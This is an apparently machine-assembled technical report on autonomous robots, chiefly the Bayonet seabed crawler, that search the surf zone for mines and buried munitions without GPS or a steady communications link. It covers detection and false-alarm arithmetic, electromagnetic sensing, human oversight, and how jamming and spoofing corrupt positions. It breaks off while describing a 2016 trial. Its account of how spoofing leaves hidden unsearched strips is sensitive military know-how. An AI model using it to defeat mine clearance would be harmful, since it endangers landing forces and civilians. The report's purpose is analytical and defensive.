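# Autonomous detection of explosive ordnance in the surf zone without dependable GPS or communications: reliability and human oversight

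## The surf zone, the search task and how reliability is measured

The surf zone is the strip of water along a beach where waves break. Before landing troops or supplies, armed forces search it for explosive ordnance, which includes both laid mines and munitions that failed to explode. Divers and swimmers have long done this work by hand. Navies now want robots, including seabed crawlers and small uncrewed submarines, to take over much of it. These robots can carry automatic target recognition, software that finds suspicious objects in sensor data without human help.

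A commander who relies on an autonomous system needs to know what share of the ordnance it finds and how often it reports a rock as a mine. The accuracy of the recorded positions matters as much, because someone has to go back to them. Breaking waves make all three worse. Seawater also blocks satellite navigation signals and radio, and an enemy can jam both above the surface. Few public test results come from the surf zone. Most come from deeper or calmer water, and a detection rate measured in 20 m of still water is weak evidence of performance in 2 m of surf.

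### The zones and the ordnance in them

*Mine Warfare* (1996), a U.S. Navy and Marine Corps publication, divides coastal water by depth. Its surf zone runs from the high-water mark to a depth of 10 feet (3 m), and its very shallow water from 10 to 40 feet (3 to 12 m). Oceanographers define the surf zone as wherever waves are breaking, so it shifts with the tide and the size of the waves. In *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, described the Navy's 10-foot limit as a typical worldwide average, and using it gives planners a fixed boundary. The difference matters when reading test results, because a trial in 2 m of water on a calm day took place in the Navy's surf zone but may have involved no breaking waves.

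The width of the surf zone varies far more than its depth. It may be tens of metres on a steep beach and a kilometre on a flat one.

The Navy and Marine Corps list many kinds of mine for the surf zone. Some lie on the bottom and fire when a craft touches them, presses on them or pushes over a rod standing on top. Influence mines respond without contact to the magnetism, noise or pressure change of a passing vessel. Moored mines float on a cable above an anchor. Defenders may mix all of these with obstacles meant to stop landing craft. Very shallow water has much the same types of mine but fewer obstacles.

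In *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001), the National Research Council used a nominal enemy defence of 13,700 anti-tank and anti-personnel mines and 600 obstacles, spread through the surf and the landing area along 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km) of coast. This is about two mines per metre of shoreline.

Old munitions pose a different search problem because they were not laid in a pattern and many are small. They come from past battles, coastal firing ranges and dumping at sea. A 155 mm artillery shell is about 15 cm across. By comparison, when the National Research Council (2000) discussed the resolution a sonar search needs, it considered mines ranging from a sphere 3 feet (0.9 m) in diameter to a cylinder 21 inches (53 cm) across and 10 to 20 feet (3 to 6 m) long.

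### What breaking waves do to a search

Sonar, which builds a picture from reflected sound, is the main tool for hunting mines in deeper water. In the surf zone, breaking waves fill the water with bubbles that make noise and absorb the sonar's sound. According to the National Research Council, no sound from an offshore sonar gets through the line of breakers towards the beach. A ship outside the surf therefore cannot search it with sonar, and the sensor has to go in. The National Academies ranked environmental factors by their importance to mine warfare, rating acoustic properties high in every zone from very shallow water outwards but entering "N/A" for the surf zone.

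Cameras do little better, because waves keep sand suspended in the water and visibility off a sandy beach is often less than 1 m. The council judged in 2000 that acoustic and optical search tools were generally unusable in the surf. Magnetic detectors respond to iron through sand and bubbles, but their range is very short. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps also noted that it is hard to tell from a magnetic signal alone whether the iron is a mine.

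Waves also move the searcher. According to the same doctrine, swimmers cannot keep control or search safely in any significant wave action, so some mines may remain where they are densest. A robot can stay down longer, but the water pushes it around too. Currents in the surf can exceed 1 m per second. *Crawler Reconnaissance* (Office of Naval Research, 2003) describes a surf crawler that weighed 90 pounds (41 kg) and drove through water at about 0.6 m per second. Sonar software that builds an image line by line relies on a steady track, so a wave that pushes the vehicle sideways distorts the image. Slipping wheels or tracks also give a false measure of distance travelled.

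Mines can also become buried. A mine can partly bury itself on impact. Waves then scour sand from around it until it settles into the pit and the sand closes over it. Migrating ridges of sand can also cover it, as can the normal beach cycle, in which storms strip sand away and calmer weather brings it back. In the surf, these processes can bury a mine up to 1 m deep, and the next storm may uncover it. Small anti-personnel mines also move with the waves and currents, and the National Research Council thought they might collect in rip channels, the gaps in a sandbar through which water runs back to sea.

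Search results in the surf therefore go out of date quickly. The council put the useful life of a seabed survey there at about a week, and as little as a day in a storm. If a returning vehicle finds nothing at an object's recorded position, the navigation may have been wrong, sand may have covered the object, or the object may have moved. The vehicle may be unable to distinguish between these cases.

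Very shallow water is easier for sonar, but mines bury faster there than in deeper water. The National Research Council observed in 2001 that fishing boats, yachts and commercial traffic had left more clutter (harmless objects that resemble ordnance to a sensor) there than in any other zone. At the time, trained sea mammals were the only fielded means of finding buried mines in very shallow water.

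Any performance figure should be reported with the wave conditions, which people have often measured crudely. The Office of Naval Research reported in *Revolutionizing the Waves* (2024) that US forces still estimated wave height by eye, measured depth with a ruler and sometimes used a tennis ball to gauge speed. The office was testing a stereo camera and a small drone as replacements.

### The steps of a search

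Mine hunting clears mines one at a time. Minesweeping, the older method, drags cutting gear or equipment that imitates a ship's signature through an area to clear every mine in its path. Neither was standard practice in the surf in 2000, when explosive nets and line charges were the main way to open a lane. A robot that can hunt mines there would give commanders an alternative to explosives.

Detection comes first in the hunt, when a sensor or algorithm picks something up and marks it as a contact. In the next step, classification, an operator or the software examines the contact more closely, usually with a higher-resolution sonar and perhaps from another angle, and labels it mine-like or not. Under US doctrine, a contact stays on the list as mine-like unless someone can confidently call it harmless.

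Identification establishes what the object is. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps want this done optically, by a diver or a remotely operated vehicle with a camera, so that crews do not use charges on scrap or mistake harmless objects for a minefield. In water with less than a metre of visibility, the camera has to be almost touching the object.

Location means fixing the contact's position and recording it. The doctrine places this step before identification because a diver or second vehicle must often return to the spot to identify the object. Crews record latitude and longitude to a thousandth of a minute, which is 1.9 m north to south, and note which navigation sensor and map reference they used. The true error in the position may be many times larger than the precision to which it is recorded.

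Reacquisition is the return to that position to find the same object again. Its difficulty depends on how a force divides the work. In what US crews call "blow as you go", the unit that detects a mine destroys it before moving on, so it barely needs reacquisition. In "bumper pool", one unit searches and another follows to identify and destroy the mines. This is faster for the searchers, but the second unit depends on the recorded positions. Before satellite navigation, relocating contacts was slow and sometimes failed. By 1996, every US mine countermeasures unit used GPS, and the Navy and Marine Corps called relocation routine. Their experience came from ships and helicopters with antennas in the open air, and the ships' sonars needed about 50 feet (15 m) of water. Without GPS, relocating contacts becomes difficult again.

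Designers of surf robots have recognised the problem for two decades. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) described a US Navy programme in which several vehicles would search a beach or surf zone together and send back images of suspected mines. The vehicles would also have to record each position accurately enough for the object to be reacquired, and then demonstrate reacquiring it.

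Neutralisation destroys the munition or makes it harmless. An explosion beside a mine does not prove that the mine has been neutralised, so the doctrine calls for a diver or vehicle to go back and check, immediately if time allows and otherwise after the operation.

### Measuring reliability

Probability of detection is the share of ordnance in the search area that the search marks. A false alarm is a harmless object marked as ordnance, and analysts usually count false alarms per unit of area. Residual risk is the chance that ordnance remains after search and clearance.

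Suppose a lane 1,000 m long and 50 m wide contains 10 mines and 500 clutter objects, and software marks 90% of the mines and 5% of the clutter as contacts. On average, it produces 9 true contacts and 25 false ones. Only about a quarter of the contacts are mines, and the false alarm rate is 25 in 0.05 square kilometres, or 500 per square kilometre. With a tenth of the clutter, the same software would produce a tenth of the false alarms, so the false alarm rate depends on the seabed as much as on the software.

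False alarms take time to investigate. The US Marine Corps requirement that the National Research Council examined in 2001 allowed 60 to 90 minutes to clear the assault lanes, each 50 yards (46 m) wide. A single vehicle visiting 34 contacts in the illustrative lane in 90 minutes would have less than three minutes for each.

Missed mines matter more. If the software marks each of ten mines in a lane independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it marks all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It therefore has about a 65% chance of missing at least one. At the density in the council's nominal defence, a 50 m front would hold roughly 100 mines, and software with the same detection rate would almost certainly miss at least one.

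If a second pass is independent of the first, each mine has only a 1% chance of being missed both times, and the chance that at least one of the ten is missed both times falls to about 10%. Burial can make the passes dependent, because a sensor that cannot detect a mine under a metre of sand on the first pass cannot detect it on the second either, unless the sand has moved. The table compares three versions of the same lane. In each, a single pass marks 90% of the mines on average.

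| Illustrative case, 10 mines | Chance of at least one unmarked after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are random and independent | 65% | 10% |
| Each mine has a 5% chance of lying too deep for the sensor; other misses are random | 65% | 42% |
| Every miss is a mine too deep for the sensor | 65% | 65% |

In the middle case, further passes hardly help because the figure cannot fall below 40%. Using a different kind of sensor or waiting for the beach to change would help more than repeating the search. A single-pass trial gives 90% in all three cases, so it cannot show which one applies.

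Operators can also lower the threshold at which the software marks an object. If that raised detection to 95% and the share of clutter marked to 15%, the chance of at least one miss would drop to 40%, but false contacts would rise from 25 to 75. Reports therefore need to give each detection rate together with the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

The denominator used to calculate detection probability matters just as much. The U.S. Navy and U.S. Marine Corps glossary defines detection probability as the number of mines detected on a run divided by the number of "detectable" mines within the sensor's path. It describes an unburied mine resting on the bottom as "therefore susceptible to minehunting operations". If two of ten mines are buried beyond the sensor's reach and it marks on average 90% of the other eight, a tester who counts only detectable mines reports 90%, but the figure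 for all the ordnance present is 72%. A landing force needs the second figure because burial is common in the surf.

After detection, a mine must still be reacquired, identified and neutralised. If each of these steps succeeds 95% of the time, a mine in the lane has a 77% chance of being destroyed, and the chance that at least one survives rises to about 93%. Gaps in coverage increase that chance further, because even a good sensor cannot detect a mine in an area it misses. Mine hunters call an accidental gap a "holiday".

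US doctrine accepts that nobody can guarantee complete clearance and gives clearing 99.5% of mines as an example of a goal. In the ten-mine lane, that would leave about a 5% chance that at least one mine survives. Such a figure is hard to verify outside a test range, because nobody knows how many mines were there to begin with. The estimated residual risk therefore depends on what people believed before the search. If intelligence suggests an even chance that a lane holds a single mine, and a search with a 90% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the chance that the mine is there falls to about 9%. If the sensor could find only half of such mines, the same result would leave the chance at 33%.

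### Seawater, jamming and spoofing

Dissolved salt makes seawater conduct electricity, so a radio wave entering it sets up currents that turn the wave's energy into heat. At frequencies well below 1 gigahertz, the wave's amplitude falls to about 37% over roughly 503/√(σf) metres, where f is the frequency in hertz and σ is the water's conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre. This distance is 25 cm at 1 megahertz. At the frequency of the main civilian GPS signal, about 1.6 gigahertz, it is about a centimetre, and 10 cm of seawater cuts the signal's power by a factor of ten million or more. Very low frequencies reach several metres down, but they need very large transmitters and carry little data.

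A submerged vehicle therefore has neither GPS nor ordinary radio, even in peacetime. It navigates by dead reckoning, adding up its measured motion from a known starting point, so its position error grows as it travels. It communicates by sound, using acoustic modems that carry far less data than radio. Very shallow water is a partial exception, because a crawler at a depth of one metre may be able to hold an antenna above the waves.

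Jamming masks a signal with noise. It affects an underwater robot indirectly but seriously, because the robot relies on signals received or sent above the water. The robot needs a position when it starts, and it may later surface or raise an antenna for a satellite fix that cancels its accumulated position error. It may also send messages by sound to a buoy or boat that relays them by radio. Jamming can block the starting position, the later fixes and the radio relay, so the robot continues with a growing position error and cannot report to anyone.

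Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one. It can do more harm than jamming because the vehicle may not detect the error. If a false fix shifts the starting point 20 m to one side, accurate dead reckoning preserves that shift for the whole mission. In the illustrative lane, the robot would leave a strip 20 m wide unsearched, 40% of the area, while its log showed full coverage. If the mines were spread evenly, four of the ten would lie in that strip.

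### People in the loop and on the loop

A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. The same robot can use different arrangements at different steps. The Office of Naval Research crawler of 2003 was meant to search and reject clutter by itself, then send a picture of any object it classified as a threat to a remote operator for identification. The choice of arrangement matters most at neutralisation, which is also the step where the US directive on autonomous weapons becomes relevant.

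When the link breaks, a machine that needs approval has to either stop or keep searching and save its requests for later. A machine under supervision can continue, but the supervisor cannot see what it is doing or stop it, so in practice nobody is on the loop. People therefore have to decide before launch what the machine may do while the link is down.

The stage at which a person enters the process also limits which errors they can catch. An operator who reviews the 34 contacts from the illustrative lane can reject the 25 false ones but cannot find the tenth mine, because the system never marked it. Review can also add misses. If the operator wrongly dismisses one true contact in ten, the chance that at least one mine stays in the lane rises from 65% to 88%. Finding the unmarked mine requires access to the raw sensor data or a second search by other means. Without either, whoever decides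 to open the lane has to allow for the possibility of a missed mine.

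## The US Marine Corps crawler for the surf zone

The Bayonet 250, made by Greensea Systems of Vermont, is a tracked robot that drives along the seabed, through the surf and up the beach. It is 1.2 m square and 38 cm high and weighs 177 kg, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Marines seek to solve the puzzle of mine detection* (2025). By July 2026 the US Marine Corps had acquired or ordered 19 of them to look for explosive ordnance in the surf zone and very shallow water. Neither Greensea nor the Marine Corps appears to have published what share of ordnance the vehicle finds.

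### From research crawler to purchase

The idea dates back to at least the early 2000s, when the Office of Naval Research paid Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company, to turn its small land robots into surf crawlers. The office's fact sheet, *Surf Zone Crawler Reconnaissance*, lists touch sensors, a magnetic detector and a metal-detecting coil, all then in development. Operators would release one or many crawlers to map a stretch of seabed, then use crawlers to identify and neutralise what the search had found. Tom Swean, who funded the work for the office, said in 2003 that the current challenge was communicating under water.

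Former Foster-Miller employees Arnis Mangolds and Mike Farinella later worked at C-2 Innovations, which Mangolds founded. The company built two surf crawlers, the Sea Otter and the larger Sea Ox. ECO Magazine's *Meet the New Bayonet Ocean Vehicles Team* describes how Greensea launched a new firm to take over the designs and sell them under the name Bayonet.

In January 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology for military use, invited companies to propose an amphibious robot for the Marines. The unit's *Autonomous Amphibious Response Vehicle (A2RV)* (2022) required a vehicle that could work from a depth of 40 feet (12 m) to the beach exit, possibly at night and in sea state 3 (waves of roughly 0.5 to 1.25 m). The vehicle had to detect, identify and locate ordnance, travel to it and neutralise it, with full or partial autonomy. The published requirements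 set no minimum probability of detection or maximum false alarm rate.

The unit chose two proposals out of 67, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Autonomous Amphibious Response Vehicles Chosen for Rapid Prototyping* (2022). One was the Bayonet 250, whose automatic target recognition was developed with the software company SeeByte. The other was Nauticus Robotics and VideoRay's Terranaut, which had thrusters so that it could swim as well as crawl. In Breaking Defense's *DIU taps Nauticus Robotics to develop amphibious, mine-hunting drone*, the Nauticus executive Donnelly Bohan said that a crawler that meets a log cannot tell which way around is shorter, but the Terranaut could swim over it. Bohan also listed traction among the design problems, since a vehicle light enough to swim has little weight to press its tracks into the sand.

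Nauticus completed the first phase of the competition in April 2023 (Marine Technology News, *Nauticus Robotics' Robotic AI Mine-Detection Project Passes First Phase*, 2023). Marines were to evaluate both prototypes that autumn. The Defense Innovation Unit does not appear to have published a comparison, but the crawler orders announced since then have gone to Greensea.

The Marine Corps buys the Bayonet through a programme called Littoral Explosive Ordnance Neutralization (LEON). HigherGov's *EOD Systems*, a summary of budget documents, lists the other parts of the programme as a remotely operated vehicle, an uncrewed submarine, an uncrewed boat, and diving gear with neutralisation tools. The aim is to find safe lanes through a minefield so that landing forces can avoid the mines, according to the product manager, Rick Daley, quoted in Schmidt's *LEON and the Corps’ Robotic Revolution in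 the Global Littorals* (2023). False alarms are less harmful when forces only need to avoid mines, because a landing craft can go round a rock mistaken for a mine if there is room, but missed mines and wrong positions remain just as dangerous.

The Marine Corps had six of the crawlers by mid-2025. It then ordered nine more for $9 million, which also covered spare parts and refurbishing the first six, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Greensea IQ Awarded US Marine Corps Contract for Continuing Acquisition* (2025). It considered no bidder other than Greensea. In July 2026 it ordered another four for $3.7 million, about $0.9 million each, according to Marine Technology News' *Greensea IQ to Provide Four Bayonet 250 AUGVs for the Marine Corps* (2026).

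### Why a crawler suits the surf

A swimming vehicle has roughly the same density as water, so each wave carries it back and forth and a strong current pushes it off course. A crawler is denser than water and grips the sand. It can stop, turn on the spot and hold a sensor close to the bottom, which magnetic detectors require. It can also search the last strip of shallow water, where a swimming vehicle would run aground.

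Marine Technology News' *Seafloor Crawlers*, the manufacturer's account of the Sea Otter and Sea Ox, also credits their low profile with keeping them in the slower water near the seabed. Under waves, though, that layer is usually only centimetres thick, so most of a 38 cm high vehicle stands above it, and weight probably helps more than the low profile does.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose buoyancy cancels half the weight of a crawler the size of the Bayonet 250. The crawler then presses on the sand with about 870 newtons and, if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, its tracks can hold against about 435 newtons. The drag on a blunt object is roughly ½ρAv², where ρ is the density of seawater, A is the frontal area (here 0.46 square metres) and v is the speed of the water past it. At 1 m per second, the drag is about 240 newtons and the tracks hold. At 2 m per second, which water under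 a large breaking wave can briefly reach, the drag is about 950 newtons and the tracks slip. Each 50 kg of lead on board would add about 220 newtons of grip. C-2 Innovations allowed operators to ballast the Sea Ox from 113 kg to 230 kg for high surf.

The Sea Ox came through 6-foot (1.8 m) surf and a 2-knot tidal stream in user trials in California, according to Marine Technology News' *Robotic Surf Crawler* (2019). Holding a straight search line in such waves is harder than surviving them. More detail is available on the SurfROVer, another company's crawler. White River Technologies tested it with a towed metal detector for SERDP-ESTCP, the Pentagon's environmental research programmes. The crawler had satellite positioning from a mast antenna and a radio link to its operators. It stayed stable in waves of up to 1.8 m but slowed once it entered the surf.

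### What a crawler gives up

According to its maker, the Bayonet moves at about 1.5 knots (2.8 km per hour) and runs for about six hours on a charge. A towed metal detector covering a 2 m strip would need 25 passes to search the illustrative lane, which is 1,000 m long and 50 m wide. This would take nine hours even with no overlaps, turns or delays from waves, so a single vehicle would have to recharge before finishing. At least six crawlers would have to work side by side to search the lane within 90 minutes, the upper end of the Marine Corps requirement of 2001. An imaging sonar covering a 20 m strip would need only three passes and just over an hour, but it would not show buried mines.

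A crawler also has to drive over ground it has not yet searched, where it may set off a contact mine. C-2 Innovations gave the Sea Ox's ground pressure as about 1.9 kilopascals, a small fraction of a person's. That figure is an average for tracks resting on flat sand. A mine sticking up under one track would bear a larger share of the weight, and whether it fired would depend on its type. Losing a Bayonet this way would cost about $0.9 million, but no diver would be in the water.

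### Sensors and control

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Greensea Systems, Inc. — Autonomous Amphibious Response Vehicle (A2RV)* describes a Bayonet 250 modified to tow a sensor array and run target recognition onboard. Greensea's possible payloads, listed in Maritime Magazines' *Greensea IQ*, include forward-looking sonar, magnetometers and sub-bottom profilers, which use sound to survey beneath the seabed. The vehicle can navigate by combining a gyroscope, a sonar that measures speed over the bottom, and GPS when an antenna is above water. The order announcements do not specify which sensors the Marines' own vehicles carry.

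Greensea calls sonar the Bayonet's primary detection tool in *Clearing the Strait*, a 2026 promotional article in gCaptain. The company says its machine-learning software picks out man-made shapes that may be mines, but gives no detection rate. A crawler can carry the sonar to within a few metres of an object, so the sound passes through less of the bubbly water. It needs another sensor to find buried mines. A towed metal detector, which the larger Bayonet 350 has used in munitions surveys, might find ordnance that sonar and a camera would miss.

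Operators can control the vehicle through a tether, a cable that carries commands and images. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but surf drags on it and its length limits how far the crawler can go. Alternatively, a buoy on a shorter cable can hold a radio antenna above the water. This gives the crawler more freedom, though the enemy may see the buoy or jam its signal. In either case, a person can steer, or can watch while the software drives. Marine Technology News' *Greensea IQ Launches Bayonet AUGV Training Simulator* describes operators practising both, with target recognition and obstacle avoidance switched on.

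In the third mode, the crawler follows a programmed mission alone. Daley told Schmidt that direct communication with LEON's submerged vehicles might not be possible until acoustic links were fully working. Until then, a vehicle had to follow a programme or act fully autonomously, then return to a place where Marines could recover it. Communication was still difficult twenty years after Swean's remark. In this mode, nobody is in or on the loop until the crawler returns and someone can examine its images.

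### The trial at Kodiak

Marines used the crawler at Coast Guard Base Kodiak, Alaska, in February 2026, during the cold-weather exercise Arctic Edge. *AUGV expands Marine Corps EOD capability in Arctic Edge 26 exercise* (Rivera-Camacho, 2026) reported that the crawler's task was to survey the area underwater and identify hazards before divers went in. This would reduce the divers' risk and their time in the cold.

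Chief Warrant Officer Jonathan Veenhuizen, who works with the programme and leads one of the Marine Corps' two LEON sections, said no other part of the department had anything like the vehicle and his Marines were "ready to start employing it". Matt Jackson, an engineer at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific whose team was helping to bring the vehicle into service, said it could accurately map the surf zone and record sonar and video images of objects there. His team also put data from uncrewed systems onto a digital map that other units could see.

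Rivera-Camacho's account gives no probability of detection or false alarm rate. It also omits the water depth, wave height, positioning method and control link, and mentions no test objects on the seabed. Without objects in known positions, nobody could have calculated a detection rate. The exercise is evidence that Marines can use the crawler in cold water to inspect an area ahead of divers. This is useful even if the sensor misses some mines, as long as the divers do not treat the area as clear. No results from a later trial appear to be public as of early December 2026.

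### JaiaBots

The Marine Corps also bought small swimming drones called JaiaBots in 2026 to collect data on depth, surf and other conditions at a landing beach. The $6.1 million contract covers the drones, training and further work on a version that measures depth with sound, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Jaia Robotics Wins Marine Corps Contract for JaiaBot-HYDRO Aquatic Drones*.

Marines now survey the surf zone by hand. In The Maritime Executive's *Marine Corps Picks Up Drones for Surveying the Surf Zone*, Jaia's chief executive, Ian Owen, described 24 Marines swimming in from two miles out and spending eight hours in the surf. He claimed that eight JaiaBots could do the survey in 30 to 60 minutes, but did not give the size of the beach, the wave height or the accuracy of the measurements.

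Neither article mentions detecting ordnance. The JaiaBots therefore do not replace the crawler, but their measurements could help a commander decide whether the surf is calm enough to send it in. A complete depth chart from JaiaBots would not be evidence that a beach is free of mines.

### How a crawler can fail

Waves and currents sometimes lifted crawlers off the seabed in earlier tests, according to a project description from SERDP-ESTCP. Some slopes may make crawlers unstable, and some types of seabed stop them. Nobody had measured these limits when the project began, so it was unclear whether better designs could overcome them.

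Even partial lift makes the tracks slip, which introduces errors into the crawler's record of its own position. Its log may then show no gap between two neighbouring passes when there is an unsearched strip between them.

A plunging wave or a steep step in the sand could also turn the vehicle over. C-2 Innovations built the Sea Otter to drive upright or upside down. That would help an overturned crawler escape, but it could not keep searching if its sonar and cameras were mounted only on the deck, because they would be face down in the sand.

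The processes that bury mines can also bury a crawler, especially when it stops to wait or gets stuck in mud. The Sea Otter's maker says the vehicle can hold its position for a month, but a single storm in the surf zone could bury it in that time.

Tethers, buoy cables and towed sensors can catch on nets, kelp or the obstacles that defenders place in the surf. They can also cause errors when they don't catch on anything. During the SurfROVer tests, the towed metal detector sometimes appeared to lift off the bottom and swing sideways. White River Technologies used motion sensors on the sled to correct part of the resulting position error.

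If the buoy breaks away, the crawler loses its radio link and any satellite fixes that came through the buoy. People ashore receive nothing and cannot tell whether the buoy was lost, the signal was jammed, the vehicle overturned or a mine exploded. Operators can program the Sea Otter to return after a set time, which limits how long they wait. If a crawler never comes back and has sent no data, its whole search area still counts as unsearched, including any part it covered before it failed.

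## Surveying buried munitions in the surf with electromagnetic sensors

In February 2026 a Bayonet 350, a relative of the Marine Corps crawler, towed a metal detector through the surf at Reid State Park in Maine to look for buried munitions. The detector works through sand and bubbles, and the decay of its signal can reveal what kind of object is there. The team placed test objects beforehand to measure how many the system found. The team has published the area covered but not the detection results.

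### The survey at Reid State Park

The park includes the former Maine Bombing Area, where aircrews practised with rockets during the Second World War. Beach erosion uncovered pieces of ordnance in the winter of 1996–97, according to the Portland Press Herald, and investigators later found 100 anomalies, signals that suggest buried metal.

After two severe storms exposed more debris, a drone carrying a magnetometer surveyed about 30 acres (12 hectares) of dunes and shallow water. According to Mack's *Novel Technology Enabled Rapid, Safe, Low-Cost Survey of Unexploded Ordnance*, the drone could survey about 10 acres a day, compared with one acre for a person with a metal detector. The drone produced a map of "hot spots" but could not distinguish munitions from scrap. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the next steps were to check whether the hot spots had moved and then to classify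 the objects with other sensors.

The crawler was one of these. It covered about eight acres (3.2 hectares) of surf, swash (the strip where broken waves run up and down the beach) and shoreline in five days, according to the manufacturer's account in Ocean News & Technology, *Greensea IQ Demonstrates Autonomous UXO Detection with Bayonet 350 in Live Deployment*. Greensea reported no downtime from system failures, even in a blizzard. The crawler used RTK-GPS, in which a base station at a known point measures errors in the satellite signals and sends corrections, reducing the position error from metres to centimetres.

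If the sled was 2 m wide, like an earlier model from the same sensor maker, covering eight acres required about 16 km of track, or six hours of driving at 1.5 knots. Overlapping passes, turns, tides, weather and preparation therefore probably took up most of the five days.

Before the survey, staff from the US Army Corps of Engineers placed test objects on the beach and shoreline (Farrow, 2026, *Collaborative testing demonstration seeks improvement for shorelines remediation projects*). White River Technologies, which makes the sensor, was still analysing the data at the end of April. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public, including the number of test objects, how many the system found, missed or misjudged, and how accurately it located them. The published accounts also omit the water depth, the wave height, the control link and how much of the eight acres was under water.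 It is unclear whether any test objects lay beneath breaking waves.

The survey also produced a map of suspected munitions for the Corps to investigate. Digging at those points would reveal false alarms but not missed munitions. The Corps plans to begin its own investigation of the site around 2030.

### From a pulse to a likely munition

The sensor uses electromagnetic induction. Current flows through a transmitter coil and creates a magnetic field that passes through the water, the sand and any metal below. The electronics then switch the current off abruptly, and the change in the field drives circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the metal. *Demonstration of Crawler-Towed Sensor Technologies in Challenging Nearshore Sites* (Schultz, 2017) describes White River's earlier FlexEM array, which worked on the same principle.

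These currents spread through the object and die away as its electrical resistance turns their energy into heat. They produce a weak magnetic field, which the receivers measure. The currents usually last longer in a large, thick-walled object than in a thin piece of scrap, so the rate of decay helps distinguish the two. FlexEM recorded the decay from 50 microseconds to 15 milliseconds after switch-off. Its six receivers each measured the field in three directions at 16 moments, giving 288 values, and repeated this ten times a second.

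Software then fits a model to the readings. The model treats the object as a small magnet, or dipole, whose strength and direction depend on the field reaching it:

m = A · diag(L₁, L₂, L₃) · Aᵀ · H

Here H is the transmitter's field at the object, and A describes how the object is turned. L₁, L₂ and L₃ are its principal responses (polarizabilities), which describe how strongly it reacts along each of three perpendicular axes. The object's field at a receiver is then

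B = (μ₀ / 4πr³) · [3(m · r̂)r̂ − m]

where r is the distance from object to receiver, r̂ is the direction between them and μ₀ is a constant. The software tries a position, depth and orientation, works out the principal responses that best fit the data, and compares the predicted readings with the real ones. It repeats this until the mismatch is as small as it can make it.

The last step compares the principal responses with a library of known munitions. A shell is symmetrical about its long axis, so it usually has one strong response along its length and two equal, weaker ones across it. A bent piece of plate tends to have three different responses. Surveyors call this classification, although it often also suggests the type of munition. A match does not prove that the object is explosive. In an early test, a plain 3-inch (7.6 cm) steel ball matched the BLU-26, a round bomblet of similar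 size.

The signal weakens quickly with distance. When the object is far away relative to the size of the coil, the transmitter's field falls roughly with the cube of distance, and so does the returning field. Doubling the distance can therefore reduce the signal by a factor of up to 64. A sled that slides along the seabed receives a much stronger signal than a sensor towed well above it.

Seawater also conducts electricity and adds a background signal. According to *AGC in the Marine Environment*, Billings's presentation on classifying underwater munitions, this signal varies with water depth and sensor height. Analysts can leave out the earliest readings and subtract the background that remains. In the surf, each wave changes the water depth above the sled, which probably makes the subtraction harder.

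### What a magnetometer can and cannot sense

A magnetometer is a passive sensor that measures how iron or steel distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Because this distortion falls with only the cube of distance, a magnetometer can work from a low-flying drone, which covers ground much faster than a crawler.

A magnetometer senses only ferrous metal, so it would miss an aluminium or brass object that an electromagnetic sensor could detect. The strength of the magnetic distortion also depends on how the object lies and on any permanent magnetism in the steel, so a small shell and a piece of scrap can look much the same. SERDP and ESTCP, which paid for the Maine work, planned to use the drone to find concentrations of metal and the crawler to classify individual objects.

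Most artillery shells and bombs have steel bodies, so both sensors suit a former bombing range. A landing beach may also contain plastic-cased mines with very little metal, which either sensor could miss. A high detection rate for steel shells would therefore not apply to every mine in the surf.

### How position errors become identification errors

FlexEM's two coils worked together as one transmitter, so each reading magnetised the object from only one direction. Measuring all three principal responses required readings from several angles, which the sled collected as it approached, crossed and left the object. To combine these readings, the software needed an accurate record of the sled's position and tilt at each one.

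Suppose an object lies 50 cm below a receiver, and a navigation error puts the receiver's recorded position 30 cm to one side of its true position. The assumed direction to the object is then wrong by about 31 degrees. If the object is a shell, the fit may assign part of the response along its length to one of its other axes. This makes the shell look less symmetrical, and an analyst may dismiss it as scrap even though the sensor detected it.

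Position errors that change while the sled is crossing an object distort the fit used to identify it. A constant error does less damage to identification. If a false satellite signal moves every reading 20 m east, the readings still have the right positions relative to one another, so the software can identify the shell correctly but records it 20 m from where it lies.

Slow drift instead mainly affects data combined from separate passes. *Acoustic Technologies for Detailed Munitions Surveys* (Brown, 2024) gives the error of a $100,000 inertial navigation system, a form of dead reckoning, as 0.2% of the distance travelled, or 4 mm over a 2 m pass across an object. In the illustrative 1,000 m lane, however, a crawler may drive 2,000 m between neighbouring points on adjacent passes, and the error between them could reach 4 m. Without satellite fixes, it might therefore classify an object directly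 beneath the sled but fail to combine two passes over an object near the sled's edge.

Towing the sensor adds position errors that GPS alone cannot remove. The FlexEM array was on a sled towed behind the SurfROVer crawler by a 6 m boom, while the GPS antenna was on a mast on the crawler. In surf trials, the standard deviation of the sled's heading was as high as 17 degrees, against a target of 2 degrees. A 17-degree swing of the boom moves the array about 1.8 m sideways. White River measured the angle at the hitch to correct for this. The mast also swayed. Reported object positions varied by roughly 50 cm, against a target of 35 cm, and SERDP-ESTCP attributed most of that variation to the mast's movement.

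The mast works only where the antenna stays above the surface, in water up to about 4 m deep. RTK-GPS also needs a link, usually radio, to receive corrections, so jamming can disrupt either the satellite signals or the corrections. FlexEM's display changed from green to orange and then red as position quality fell. An operator with a working link could see the problem and stop the survey, but a crawler out of contact would need its own rule for what to do.

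Sensors with more transmitters depend less on precise positioning. The UltraTEMA-4, which is towed behind a boat, has four transmitters and twelve receivers arranged to measure an object from several directions in one pass. Software can also align the data afterwards using objects that appear in neighbouring passes. Both methods make classification less sensitive to navigation errors, but a diver still needs an accurate position to find the object again.

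### Tests in breaking waves

White River's most detailed public surf results come from a trial in November 2016 at Duck, North Carolina. The SurfROVer had RTK-GPS on its mast and a fibre-optic tether to its operators. The team prepared a grid of 12 replica munitions and 4 standard metal objects in water up to 2 m deep, with a planned burial depth of 15 to 45 cm.

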